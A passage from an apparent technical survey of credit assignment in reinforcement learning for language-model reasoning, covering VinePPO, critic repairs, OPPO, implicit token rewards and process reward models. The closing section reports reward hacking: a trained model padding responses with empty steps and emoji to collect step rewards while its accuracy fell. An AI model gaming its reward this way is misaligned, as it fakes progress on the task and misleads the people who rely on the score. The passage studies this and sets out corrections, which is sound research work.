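To check the critic directly, Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated the true value of partial solutions from 256 continuations each. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within 0.05 of that estimate. For the 7B model on MATH, the critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. The critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as promising, and vice versa.

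In a harder test, the model wrote five alternative next steps from the same point, and the critic had to identify the one with the highest value. For much of training, the critic did about as well as chance (one in five). This is a serious failure because credit assignment requires telling a good next step from a bad one.

The critic's errors also grew as a solution progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic can rely on memorization early in a solution, where the text resembles the training data, but that later text resembles that data less. VinePPO's errors shrank towards the end of a solution because the model's continuations increasingly agreed with one another.

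Developers could easily miss these problems because PPO's critic scored close to 1 on explained variance, a common check that measures the share of the variation in true values that a critic's predictions account for. But much of that variation can come from differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.35 between problems and 0.1 between alternative next steps on the same problem. A critic that knew only each problem's difficulty would explain 92% of the variance but choose between next steps no better than chance.

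Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the chance of success. Their accuracy figures are consistent with this. An estimate from nine continuations can take only ten values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9. If the true value is between 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate has at most a 31% chance of landing within 0.05 of it. An accuracy of 70% to 90% is therefore possible only if most partial solutions were almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

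### Cost and blind spots

The extra sampling takes much more compute on long solutions. If a response has $n$ steps and each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, VinePPO generates roughly $Kn/2$ times as many tokens as the response contains. With $K = 9$, that is 45 times for a ten-step response, and 900 times, or about 20 million tokens, for a 23,000-token response with 200 steps. The VinePPO experiments capped responses at 1,024 tokens.

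Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) say in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* that this takes too much computation for modern long reasoning. They make the same objection to *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), which estimates advantages for segments of a response and can reuse samples by arranging them in a tree. The experiments in *Segment Policy Optimization* only went up to about 4,000 tokens.

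VinePPO also gives every token in a step the same advantage, so its credit is no finer than a step. Finer credit would need more restarts. One option in *Segment Policy Optimization* gives a segment's advantage only to the tokens to which the model assigned low probability, on the assumption that those tokens are mainly responsible for the change in value.

Zhang points out that restarting from text can add noise to credit estimates, because feeding a text back into a model does not restore the exact internal state that produced it. For an agent that uses tools, restarting from text also does not restore the outside environment, such as files the agent has changed.

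More sampling does nothing about unseen flaws, because the program still checks only the final answer of each continuation.

### Repairing the critic for long reasoning

A good critic would give similar information without the extra sampling. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance investigated why critics fail on long solutions. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO, and its responses became shorter and less accurate soon after training began. They traced this to two faults.

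One problem was that the critic began as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished responses and gave lower scores to incomplete ones. The critic's predictions therefore rose as a response got longer, whatever the response contained. PPO turns rises in predicted value into positive advantages, so early tokens received large, unwarranted ones. Yuan and colleagues argue that this bias pushed the model towards short answers.

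The other fault was in the baseline critic's training target, which was $V(s_t) + \hat{A}_t$ with $\lambda = 0.95$ rather than the final score. Very little of the final reward reaches early tokens at that setting, so the critic's predictions for those tokens were trained mostly on its own later predictions.

VC-PPO, a version of PPO, first trains the critic on responses from a frozen policy, then uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. On AIME problems with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6%, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The two scored nearly the same on science questions and programming, but most of the training data was mathematical.

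One of their ablations isolates credit assignment almost as well as VinePPO does. They kept the repaired critic and changed only the policy's $\lambda$:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1 | 29.4 |

At $\lambda = 1$ the critic supplies only a baseline, but at 0.99 changes in its predictions also determine which tokens get credit. Accuracy was 12.5 points higher at 0.99, though the exact size of the gain is uncertain because a single year's AIME has only 30 problems. Kazemnejad and colleagues had found $\lambda = 1$ best, perhaps because their critic was too inaccurate to rely on.

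A month later, much the same team added five more changes. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set the policy's $\lambda$ according to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

This gives 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so the final reward affects tokens further from the end in long responses. Their full system scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, against 50 for DAPO, a critic-free method related to GRPO. They also tested the system with each change removed in turn.

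| Version | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without training the critic first | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ for critic and policy | 33 |
| Without length-dependent $\lambda$ | 45 |
| Without a looser upper clip | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of right answers | 54 |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55 |

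The three largest drops in score all came from changes to the critic or to how its predictions are used. But VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, and without this its lead over DAPO falls from ten points to four, so credit assignment does not explain the whole lead.

A later comparison did not show even the smaller lead. In *Privy to the Foil*, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models with each method and averaged their accuracy over five sets of competition problems.

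| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.2 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 46.2 | 49.3 |
| PPO | 43.5 | 47.9 |
| VAPO | 45.3 | 47.6 |
| πPPO | 50.3 | 51.6 |

VAPO performed about as well as GRPO and worse than DAPO. The models were much smaller than the 32-billion-parameter model in the original experiments, which may explain some of the difference.

The last row is πPPO, the method Liang and colleagues propose. When πPPO's critic scores a response, it also receives two other attempts at the same problem, normally one right and one wrong. If all the other attempts failed, it receives two of them and the correct answer. The policy never gets this extra input. The input also excludes the response being scored, so the critic's prediction is still a valid baseline. The other attempts are already available because the model generates eight responses per problem.

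πPPO beat ordinary PPO by 6.8 points with the smaller model and 3.7 with the larger, under the same final-answer reward. This supports the view that PPO suffers from a poor critic. Liang and colleagues judged the critic by its explained variance and its prediction error, though, and a critic can do well on both while failing to rank next steps. Repeating the five-way ranking test would show whether πPPO's critic really assigns credit better.

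### OPPO: using the answer to estimate progress

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, estimate the value at every token without a critic or extra continuations. They use the correct answer, which the answer checker already has. For each token $a_t$, the model computes the token's probability twice, with and without the correct answer $z$ in the prompt:

$$b_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t, z)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

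A ratio above 1 means that the token fits the right answer better than the model's usual writing does. OPPO treats this as evidence of success and multiplies the odds by it:

$$\frac{V_{t+1}}{1 - V_{t+1}} = b_t \cdot \frac{V_t}{1 - V_t}$$

The starting value is the group's success rate, and a token's raw advantage is $V_{t+1} - V_t$. With $b_t = 1.5$, a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6, while a value of 0.95 rises only to 0.966. The same $b_t$ therefore gives a token a larger raw advantage when the outcome is still uncertain.

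OPPO's update is approximate because the denominator of $b_t$ is the token's ordinary probability, which covers both successful and failed responses. An exact update of the odds would use the token's probability among failed responses only. If $b_t$ is 1.5 and its numerator is accurate, Bayes' rule raises a value of 0.5 to 0.75, while OPPO raises it to 0.6. At a value of 0.1 the two nearly agree, with Bayes' rule giving 0.15 and OPPO giving 0.143. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is largest near 0.5, where OPPO also gives tokens the most weight.

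OPPO then replaces the sign of each raw advantage with the sign of the response's outcome, and normalizes the results across the group afterwards. In the tank example, a raw advantage of +0.33 for the sound second step would become −0.33, a bigger penalty than the neutral first step gets. OPPO therefore concentrates the training signal on influential tokens but still penalizes good steps in failed responses.

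Without this rule, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 49.5% to 43.0%, below GRPO's 46.4%. Li and colleagues explain that words associated with the right answer can earn credit even in faulty reasoning. Accurate advantage estimates would not need such a rule, so these estimates must often have the wrong sign.

With the rule in place, OPPO beat GRPO and DAPO on all seven benchmarks. These are some of the results for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

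| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 54.0 | 46.4 |
| GRPO with OPPO | 76.0 | 58.5 | 49.5 |
| GRPO with OPPO, 32B model scores the tokens | 77.4 | 60.0 | 51.3 |
| DAPO | 74.2 | 55.8 | 47.0 |
| DAPO with OPPO | 76.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |

The second row is the better test of credit assignment, because a larger scoring model brings in outside knowledge. Using $b_t$ without tracking the value or limiting extreme ratios gave 46.5% on AIME, almost the same as GRPO.

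The gains were largest on long responses. On MATH-500, OPPO led GRPO by 0.7 points for responses of up to 256 tokens and by 10.8 points for those over 1,024. However, the same length group may contain different problems for each method, because response length depends on the model.

### Double-rollout training: one restart near the end

Qian and colleagues make repeated sampling practical on long solutions by restarting from only one point in each response. Their method, developed at Nvidia, keeps the first 90% of the reasoning and samples eight continuations from there. The average reward of those continuations replaces the original reward, and GRPO applies it to the whole response. This roughly doubles the compute needed to generate responses.

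VinePPO started from evidence that final answers can depend on luck. When the model was given the first 90% of short, correct responses to hard problems and finished them again, only 74% of the new endings were right on average. Many failed responses also led to right answers when the model rewrote the ending.

Qian and colleagues trained two models with about 30 billion parameters each, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano and a Qwen3 model. The table averages their results over three years of AIME and over two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

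| Method | AIME, Nemotron | AIME, Qwen3 | Code, Nemotron | Code, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 89.3 | 87.8 | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| GRPO | 90.8 | 90.3 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| GRPO, eight times the responses | 90.6 | 88.3 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| Double-rollout training | 93.8 | 91.4 | 72.7 | 74.5 |

The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where Nemotron scored 93.8% with double-rollout training and 89.2% with GRPO. On the 2026 AIME, it scored 95.4% and 91.5%, respectively. Double-rollout training peaked after 16 to 30 updates, compared with 30 to 45 for GRPO. Some of the other gains are only about a point, and Qian and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its scores on these same tests.

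The method does not give tokens separate credit, so its gain comes from a different source than VinePPO's. Averaging the rewards of eight endings gives tokens before the cut a reward with the same expected value as the original but less noise. The new reward does not depend on which tokens appear after the cut, so it contributes nothing to the average update for those tokens.

Less noise may not explain the whole gain, because GRPO with eight times as many responses also reduced noise but did no better than ordinary GRPO. Double-rollout training also replaces some responses. If a response has a wrong answer but an above-average new score, the model trains on one of the correct continuations instead. Qian and colleagues say this replacement helps, but they don't report results for it separately.

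Where the reasoning is cut also matters. Keeping 50% to 90% of it worked well, with accuracy of 93.8% to 95.4% on the 2026 AIME. Keeping 25% or less made the model worse than when it started, because the score given to the reasoning then mainly reflects how hard the problem is. Keeping 99% gave 90.6% accuracy, because the text before the cut often already contains the answer. At any cut, reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer through a faulty step still gets a high score.

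## Token rewards learned from whole-response labels

Almost no training data labels individual tokens. People can say which of two answers they prefer, and a program can check a final answer, but *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that labelling every token costs too much. RLMEC instead learned from a stronger model's corrections. A cheaper approach is to train a model on whole-response labels and derive token rewards from it. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) calls such models implicit process reward models.

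He and colleagues describe the assumption behind this approach as "largely heuristic". A model that scores whole responses well may still score their parts incorrectly. These methods also add a second model, so it is again unclear whether a gain comes from finer-grained credit or from extra information.

### Splitting a score into token rewards

The most common way to get token rewards compares two language models. One is a frozen reference model $\pi_\text{ref}$. The other, $\pi_\phi$, usually starts as a copy of it and trains on the whole-response labels. The score of a response $y$ is defined as

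$$r_\phi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_\text{ref}(y)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. A response scores well if training has made it more likely. As in the policy gradient, the logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$r_\phi(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\text{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for one token. Training fits only the sum of the terms to the whole-response labels, using whatever loss suits those labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that this works for a range of losses.

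Suppose a model answers an algebra problem with the three tokens "x", "=" and "4", and $\beta = 1$. The table shows invented probabilities for two trained models that give this response the same score.

| Token | Reference probability | Model A | Reward from A | Model B | Reward from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.41 |
| "=" | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.10 | 0.99 | +0.10 |
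| "4" | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 | 0.40 | +0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.09 | 0.297 | +1.19 | 0.297 | +1.19 |

Both models make the response 3.3 times as likely, so both fit a label of "correct" equally well. Model A gives nearly all the credit to the answer, while model B gives a third of it to the opening. Any other split with the same total would fit too.

Labels on other responses narrow the possible splits. If many responses that start with "x" are wrong, model B's reward for "x" raises their scores too, so training will lower that reward. If every possible response had an exact score, only one split would remain, because the trained model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1.

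A derivation by Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, shows what that split would be. For an ideally trained model $\pi^*$,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\text{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward for the token and $V^*$ is the value of a partial response under the best policy, with a KL penalty for leaving the reference model. If the true reward comes only at the end, an earlier token's log-ratio is simply the change in value across that token. An ideal log-ratio reward therefore does the work of a critic. Real models see labels for a tiny fraction of possible responses, so their splits also depend on how the network happens to generalize.

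### ABC: spreading the score by attention

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which takes its token weights from an ordinary reward model and needs no second language model. The reward model computes its score $R$ at the last token, using attention weights to combine information from all the tokens. ABC averages these weights over the attention heads of the last layer, rescales them to add up to 1, and gives each token a reward of $\alpha_t R$, where $\alpha_t$ is the token's rescaled weight.

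The three tasks were writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, summarizing Reddit posts with GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and answering single requests with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. None of them involved reasoning. The baseline was PPO with the score on the last token, and a control called Uniform split the score equally among all tokens. The table shows the average reward over training, with 95% confidence intervals.

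| Task | PPO | Uniform | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, Uniform achieved 86% of ABC's gain without information about which tokens mattered, so most of that gain came from giving the reward earlier. In the film reviews, Uniform did worse than PPO, while ABC reached PPO's best reward in fewer than half the steps. Using the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's helped much less there, so the reward model's attention seems to carry useful information.

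An automatic judge also preferred the ABC dialogue model's answers to the PPO model's 69.3% of the time. This comparison did not include Uniform.

Spreading the reward made the most difference when responses were long. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be at least 140 tokens long, PPO runs often collapsed, while Uniform and ABC stayed stable. They had not searched extensively for better PPO settings, and they say other settings might have prevented some of the failures.

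Chan and colleagues argue that ABC cannot change which policy is best, since the token rewards add up to the original score. But it can still distort credit during training, because PPO credits a token only with rewards from its own position onward. If a 100-token response scores 5 and Uniform gives each token 0.05, the last token is credited with at most 0.05, even if it determined the whole score. ABC has the same problem whenever a late token changes the rewards of earlier ones.

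Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the response's score, even when the response has both good and bad parts. This is the problem that motivated token rewards. *SCAR* (2025) calls the weights "a heuristic proxy for importance" and instead uses Shapley values, which measure how much each piece of text adds to the score on average when it is combined with different sets of the other pieces.

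He and colleagues class ABC as a redistribution of an existing reward. The experiments are consistent with this, since ABC mostly makes training faster and more stable.

### Reinforced Token Optimization: a DPO model as the scorer

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which Zhong and colleagues propose, takes its log-ratios from a model trained with DPO on preference pairs. PPO then trains a separate policy with the reward

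$$r_t = \beta_1 \log \frac{\pi_\text{dpo}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\text{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})} - \beta_2 \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_\text{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives an ordinary reward model's score for the whole response, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTO on chat, using Llama-3-8B and a public set of preference pairs. They also moved the DPO rewards within the response to see whether their position mattered. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (adjusted for answer length) and Arena-Hard (adjusted for style).

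| Version | Where the DPO rewards go | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model itself | – | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| PPO | Not used | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | On each token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | At the end of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | On the last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | On each token, with their total subtracted at the end | 27.52 | 19.2 |

RTO's lead over PPO is hard to interpret on its own because PPO's reward model and critic had 8 billion parameters each, while RTO's had 1 billion each, and the policy's learning rate also differed. The same differences apply to the comparison in which RTO matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data.

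Comparing RTO with DDPO is more informative because the DPO rewards have the same total in both and only their position changes. Moving them from each token to the last token lowered scores by 5.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.2 on Arena-Hard. In a separate summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 chose RTO's summaries over the last-token version's in 67% of 100 comparisons. These results are among the best evidence that the position of a reward matters, although they come from chat and summarization rather than reasoning.

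RS-PPO subtracts the DPO model's total at the end, so the total reward for a response is the ordinary reward model's score, apart from the KL penalty. It performed about as well as RTO. He and colleagues class RTO as a method that adds information to the reward, but this ablation suggests that the DPO model's total contributes little.

The DPO model still supplies information about partial responses. In PPO's advantage formula, adding its token rewards and subtracting their total at the end of the response has the same effect as adding the running total of those rewards to the critic's predictions. RS-PPO is therefore PPO with extra information added to the critic's predictions, and its success fits the evidence that poor value estimates hurt PPO's performance.

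A better critic might have closed some of the gap without token rewards. All the PPO runs used $\lambda = 0.95$ with responses of up to 1,024 tokens, so a reward on the last token of a long response had almost no direct effect on the early tokens. Repeating the comparison at $\lambda = 1$ would show how much of RTO's lead depends on this setting.

Zhong and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer token rewards. With a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of length $H$, a learner given only total scores may have to try all $A^H$ responses to find the best one. With token rewards, it has to try at most $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ responses, where $\xi$ is small if an ideal model gives the best response a high probability. For $A = 2$, $H = 3$ and $\xi = 1$, this is 4 responses instead of 8. But the proof assumes that the learner is given the true reward of every token. RTO infers those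 rewards from whole-response preferences, so the result does not apply to it directly.

### PRIME: learning from answer checks during training

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) applies log-ratio rewards to reasoning tasks. Its labels come from the same program that checks final answers or, for programming problems, runs test cases. Each update goes as follows.

1. The policy writes four responses to each problem, and the program scores them.
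2. Problems that are too easy or too hard drop out.
3. The reward model $\pi_\phi$ trains on these responses to predict which are correct, using $\sigma(r_\phi(y))$ as the predicted probability.
4. Its log-ratios give every token a reward. The algorithm adds up the rewards from each token onward, combines the result with the outcome reward, and applies PPO's clipped update.

The reward model and the reference model both start as copies of the initial policy, so all log-ratios are zero at first. Any differences between token rewards come from answer checks during the run.

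Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B after a short round of fine-tuning. The baseline was RLOO with outcome rewards only. RLOO is a critic-free method like GRPO that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. These are the results after 240 steps:

| Benchmark | Outcome rewards only (%) | PRIME (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
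| Minerva Math | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 38.1 | 41.0 |

PRIME's average gain over the baseline is 2.9 points. Cui and colleagues report a baseline average of 36.9, which would make the gain 4.1, but the baseline's seven scores average 38.1. Their headline gain of 15.1 points compares a longer PRIME run with the model before reinforcement learning. At 240 steps, outcome rewards alone produce about three-quarters as much improvement over that starting model as PRIME does.

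PRIME also learned faster, reaching the baseline's training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so reaching that reward took about half the time. The advantage persisted in a run of 800 steps (3.7%) and in one with 16 responses per problem (4.4%). PRIME also improved PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method.

The extra information does not come from a stronger model. Cui and colleagues found that PRIME did worse when it started with a reward model trained on 500,000 extra examples, generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, than when it started with a copy of the policy. When they kept that reward model frozen, its accuracy started high but fell as the policy's writing changed.

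Another ablation tests whether finer credit explains the gain. Cui and colleagues used the same reward model in two ways with REINFORCE. Let $v(y_{<t})$ be the sum of the log-ratio rewards before token $t$, and $v(y)$ the sum over the whole response. In one version, the running sum served only as a baseline, like a critic's prediction:

$$A_t = R - v(y_{<t})$$

In the other, the token rewards from $t$ onward were added to the outcome reward. Those rewards sum to $v(y) - v(y_{<t})$, so

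$$A_t = R + v(y) - v(y_{<t})$$

The second version did much better, and Cui and colleagues conclude that process reward models work better as rewards than as value models. But the two formulas differ only by $v(y)$, which is the same for every token in a response, so the advantages vary from token to token in the same way in both versions. Finer credit assignment therefore cannot directly explain why the second version did better.

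The more likely explanation is that $v(y)$ is a useful whole-response score. An answer checker gives 0 to every wrong response to a mathematics problem, but $v(y)$ can give a higher score to wrong responses that more closely resemble correct ones. Since $v(y_{<t})$ does not depend on token $t$, it is a baseline and does not change the average update. On average, the winning version therefore trains the policy as if every token received $R + v(y)$.

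This supports He and colleagues' suspicion that such gains come from extra information in the reward rather than from dividing the reward among tokens. The algebra is exact only for this ablation, because the main PRIME runs also subtract a group average from each token's reward. A run that gave every token $R + v(y)$ would show how much splitting the reward among tokens adds by reducing noise.

### Q-RM: scoring tokens without a language model's probabilities

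Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* that log-ratios can reward the wrong tokens. In their example, a DPO model gives high rewards to line breaks in a solution to a grade-school problem and overlooks important amounts such as "$7" and "$133". They attribute this to using one model both to generate text and to judge it, since a token can be likely without being correct.

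Their alternative, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), gives each token a score $Z(s_t, a_t)$ that does not have to be a probability. It learns from pairs in which $y^w$ is the preferred response and $y^l$ the rejected one, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left(\bar{Z}(y^w) - \bar{Z}(y^l)\right) - m\right)$$

Here $\bar{Z}$ is the average token score of a response, and $m$ is a fixed margin. Apart from the constants $\beta$ and $m$, this is the loss that Xu and colleagues used on minimally edited responses. Q-RM does not need edited pairs, but it also lacks the information they provide about which tokens matter.

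The derivation of Q-RM starts from a model whose token probabilities add up to 1, then drops the term that enforces this, on the assumption that an optimal policy is almost certain of each token. That term would determine a single way to split a response's score among its tokens. Without it, even perfect labels on every response would be consistent with many splits, and the one learned would depend on how the network generalizes.

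Chen and colleagues treat $Z$ as an estimate of the action value $Q$. In their version of PPO, a token's advantage is therefore its standardized score minus the critic's prediction and a KL penalty, with no sum over later rewards. This removes the noise from later tokens if $Z$ is a good estimate, but otherwise the error in $Z$ directly affects the update.

They tested Q-RM on mathematics, reading comprehension and instruction following. For mathematics, the policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Q-RM was built on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. These are the gains in average accuracy with one attempt per problem:

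| Baseline reward | Gain with PPO (points) | Gain with REINFORCE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 5.85 | 4.70 |
| Process reward model | 4.56 | 5.73 |

Training with Q-RM also converged 12 times faster than with the outcome reward model on GSM8K and 11 times faster than with a step-level reward model on MATH.

The outcome baseline here is a learned model that estimates whether a response is good, so the gains do not show that Q-RM would beat the exact rewards now common in mathematical training, which come from a program that checks the answer. Q-RM is also more than 20 times the size of the policy, so it could bring a great deal of outside knowledge into training. Only a comparison with a whole-response reward model of the same size, trained on the same pairs, can control for that.

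Outcome reward models sometimes picked the better response more accurately than Q-RM but still trained worse policies. This favours finer credit, because Q-RM's gain is then unlikely to come from judging whole responses better. A more direct test would give each response Q-RM's average score as a single reward, as DDPO did for RTO.

### Why these rewards can miss a faulty step

Cui and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may encourage "spurious solutions", which reach right answers through wrong reasoning. But PRIME's reward model learns from the same answer checks, so its training, like a critic's, provides no direct evidence about a faulty step that doesn't lower the chance of a right answer.

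Training on whole-response labels can even lead a reward model to score a mistake above a sound step. In the two-step example, when the first step is wrong, only a second mistake can make the final answer correct, so a reward model that fits the labels well will score that mistake higher.

Such a model can still catch some errors that an answer checker would miss. If dropped minus signs usually lead to wrong answers, the model may learn to penalize them, even in a response where two of them cancel and the final answer is correct. But this works only for errors that usually lead to wrong answers in other responses, and only if the model recognizes them as the same kind of error.

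Preference labels, by contrast, can reflect an invalid step, because a person comparing two solutions may notice the step in one and choose the other. A token reward model trained on these labels can therefore get some evidence about the flaw, although the labels do not mark where it is.

Cui and colleagues do not aim to score validity. They argue that a step's correctness is hard to define, since a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach.

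Adding step labels may not supply the missing evidence. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step labels from the Math-Shepherd dataset did not further improve a log-ratio model trained on outcomes. Math-Shepherd's labels also depend on whether continuations from a step reach the right answer, so they have the same limitation as outcome labels.

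## Adding step scores to outcome rewards: gains and exploits

Whole-response labels give a model no direct evidence about which steps are valid. A process reward model is trained on labels for individual steps. Given a problem and a partial solution, it scores the latest step, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. Developers typically add these scores to the reward for a right answer.

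### Where the step labels come from

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label 800,000 steps of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and published the labels as PRM800K. They trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose among many answers to each problem, reaching 78.2% accuracy on part of MATH. They did not use PPO or any other reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the answers.

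Human marking is expensive, so many developers label steps by sampling continuations instead. In a typical version, a model finishes the solution eight times from the end of each step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

This rule mislabels steps in both directions. If an arithmetic slip leaves a 20% chance of recovery, at least one of eight continuations succeeds 83% of the time, so the rule usually labels the slip "correct". On a very hard problem, a sound step may leave only a 5% chance of success, and the rule then labels it wrong 66% of the time. The labels measure whether the model can still reach the answer, which is also what a critic estimates.

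ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Scores vary widely with the labels used in training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* lists a score of 56.5 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K and 28.9 for one trained on continuation labels. Another model of the same size scored 74.3 after learning from a stronger model's judgments.

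### How padding beats solving

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added step scores to the reward in PPO with a critic. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using continuation labels from a 7-billion-parameter model. Every run rewarded right answers, and the table shows what each run added to that reward.

| Added to the reward for a right answer | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
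|---|---|
| No training at all | 24.90 |
| Nothing | 30.58 |
| A learned score for the whole response | 30.57 |
| Step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 |
| Normalized step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 |
| Normalized step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 |
| Step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
| Step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

After training with unmodified step scores, the model was less than half as accurate as before. Its responses became much longer, with many more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a series, the model wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96. It then wrote steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. The response earned 146.42 in total, although a right answer was worth only 5. Since no step can score more than 1, the response must have had over 140 steps.

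This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. For example, three useful steps that score 0.95 each add up to 2.85, and a right answer adds 5, for a total reward of 7.85. A response with ten empty steps that score 0.9 each and no answer gets a higher reward of 9.

The process reward model learned to detect errors rather than measure progress, and an empty step such as "Establish formula" contains no error, so its score is not exactly a mistake. The problem is adding up scores that are nearly always positive.

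### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tried two corrections. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and removes anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

Most steps then earn nothing, and a step with a low score loses reward. An extra step can never raise the total.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with $K$ steps,

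$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

When PPO adds up the rewards from step $k$ onward, the later scores cancel, leaving only $r_k$. Each step before the last therefore gets credit for its own score and the final answer, and adding more steps afterwards does not increase that credit. The last step's credit depends only on the answer check.

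The next table applies both corrections to three sets of scores, with $\eta = 0.9$. It leaves out the reward for a right answer.

| Step scores | Plain sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three useful steps: 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 2.85 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Ten empty steps: 0.9 each | 9.00 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Three steps, one faulty: 0.95, 0.2, 0.95 | 2.10 | −0.70 | 0.95 |

With either correction, the ten empty steps no longer come out ahead, and the reward for a right answer decides the matter.

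Delta's total in the last row doesn't reflect the faulty step, but PPO gives that step a credit of 0.2, so the fault still affects training. Delta is therefore an exception to He and colleagues' theorem that the position of a reward doesn't affect the average update. The theorem assumes that earlier rewards don't depend on later tokens, but Delta's reward for each step includes the score of the next one. If the algorithm applied Delta's total to the whole response, every step score except the first would cancel out.

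With both corrections, accuracy was 0.86 percentage points higher than with the answer check alone, or 43 more right answers out of 5,000. Chance could produce a difference that small in one comparison, but Gao and colleagues tested six models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the corrected scores helped in nearly every case. The gain is probably real but small. For the smaller models, some of it may come from the larger model that supplied the labels.

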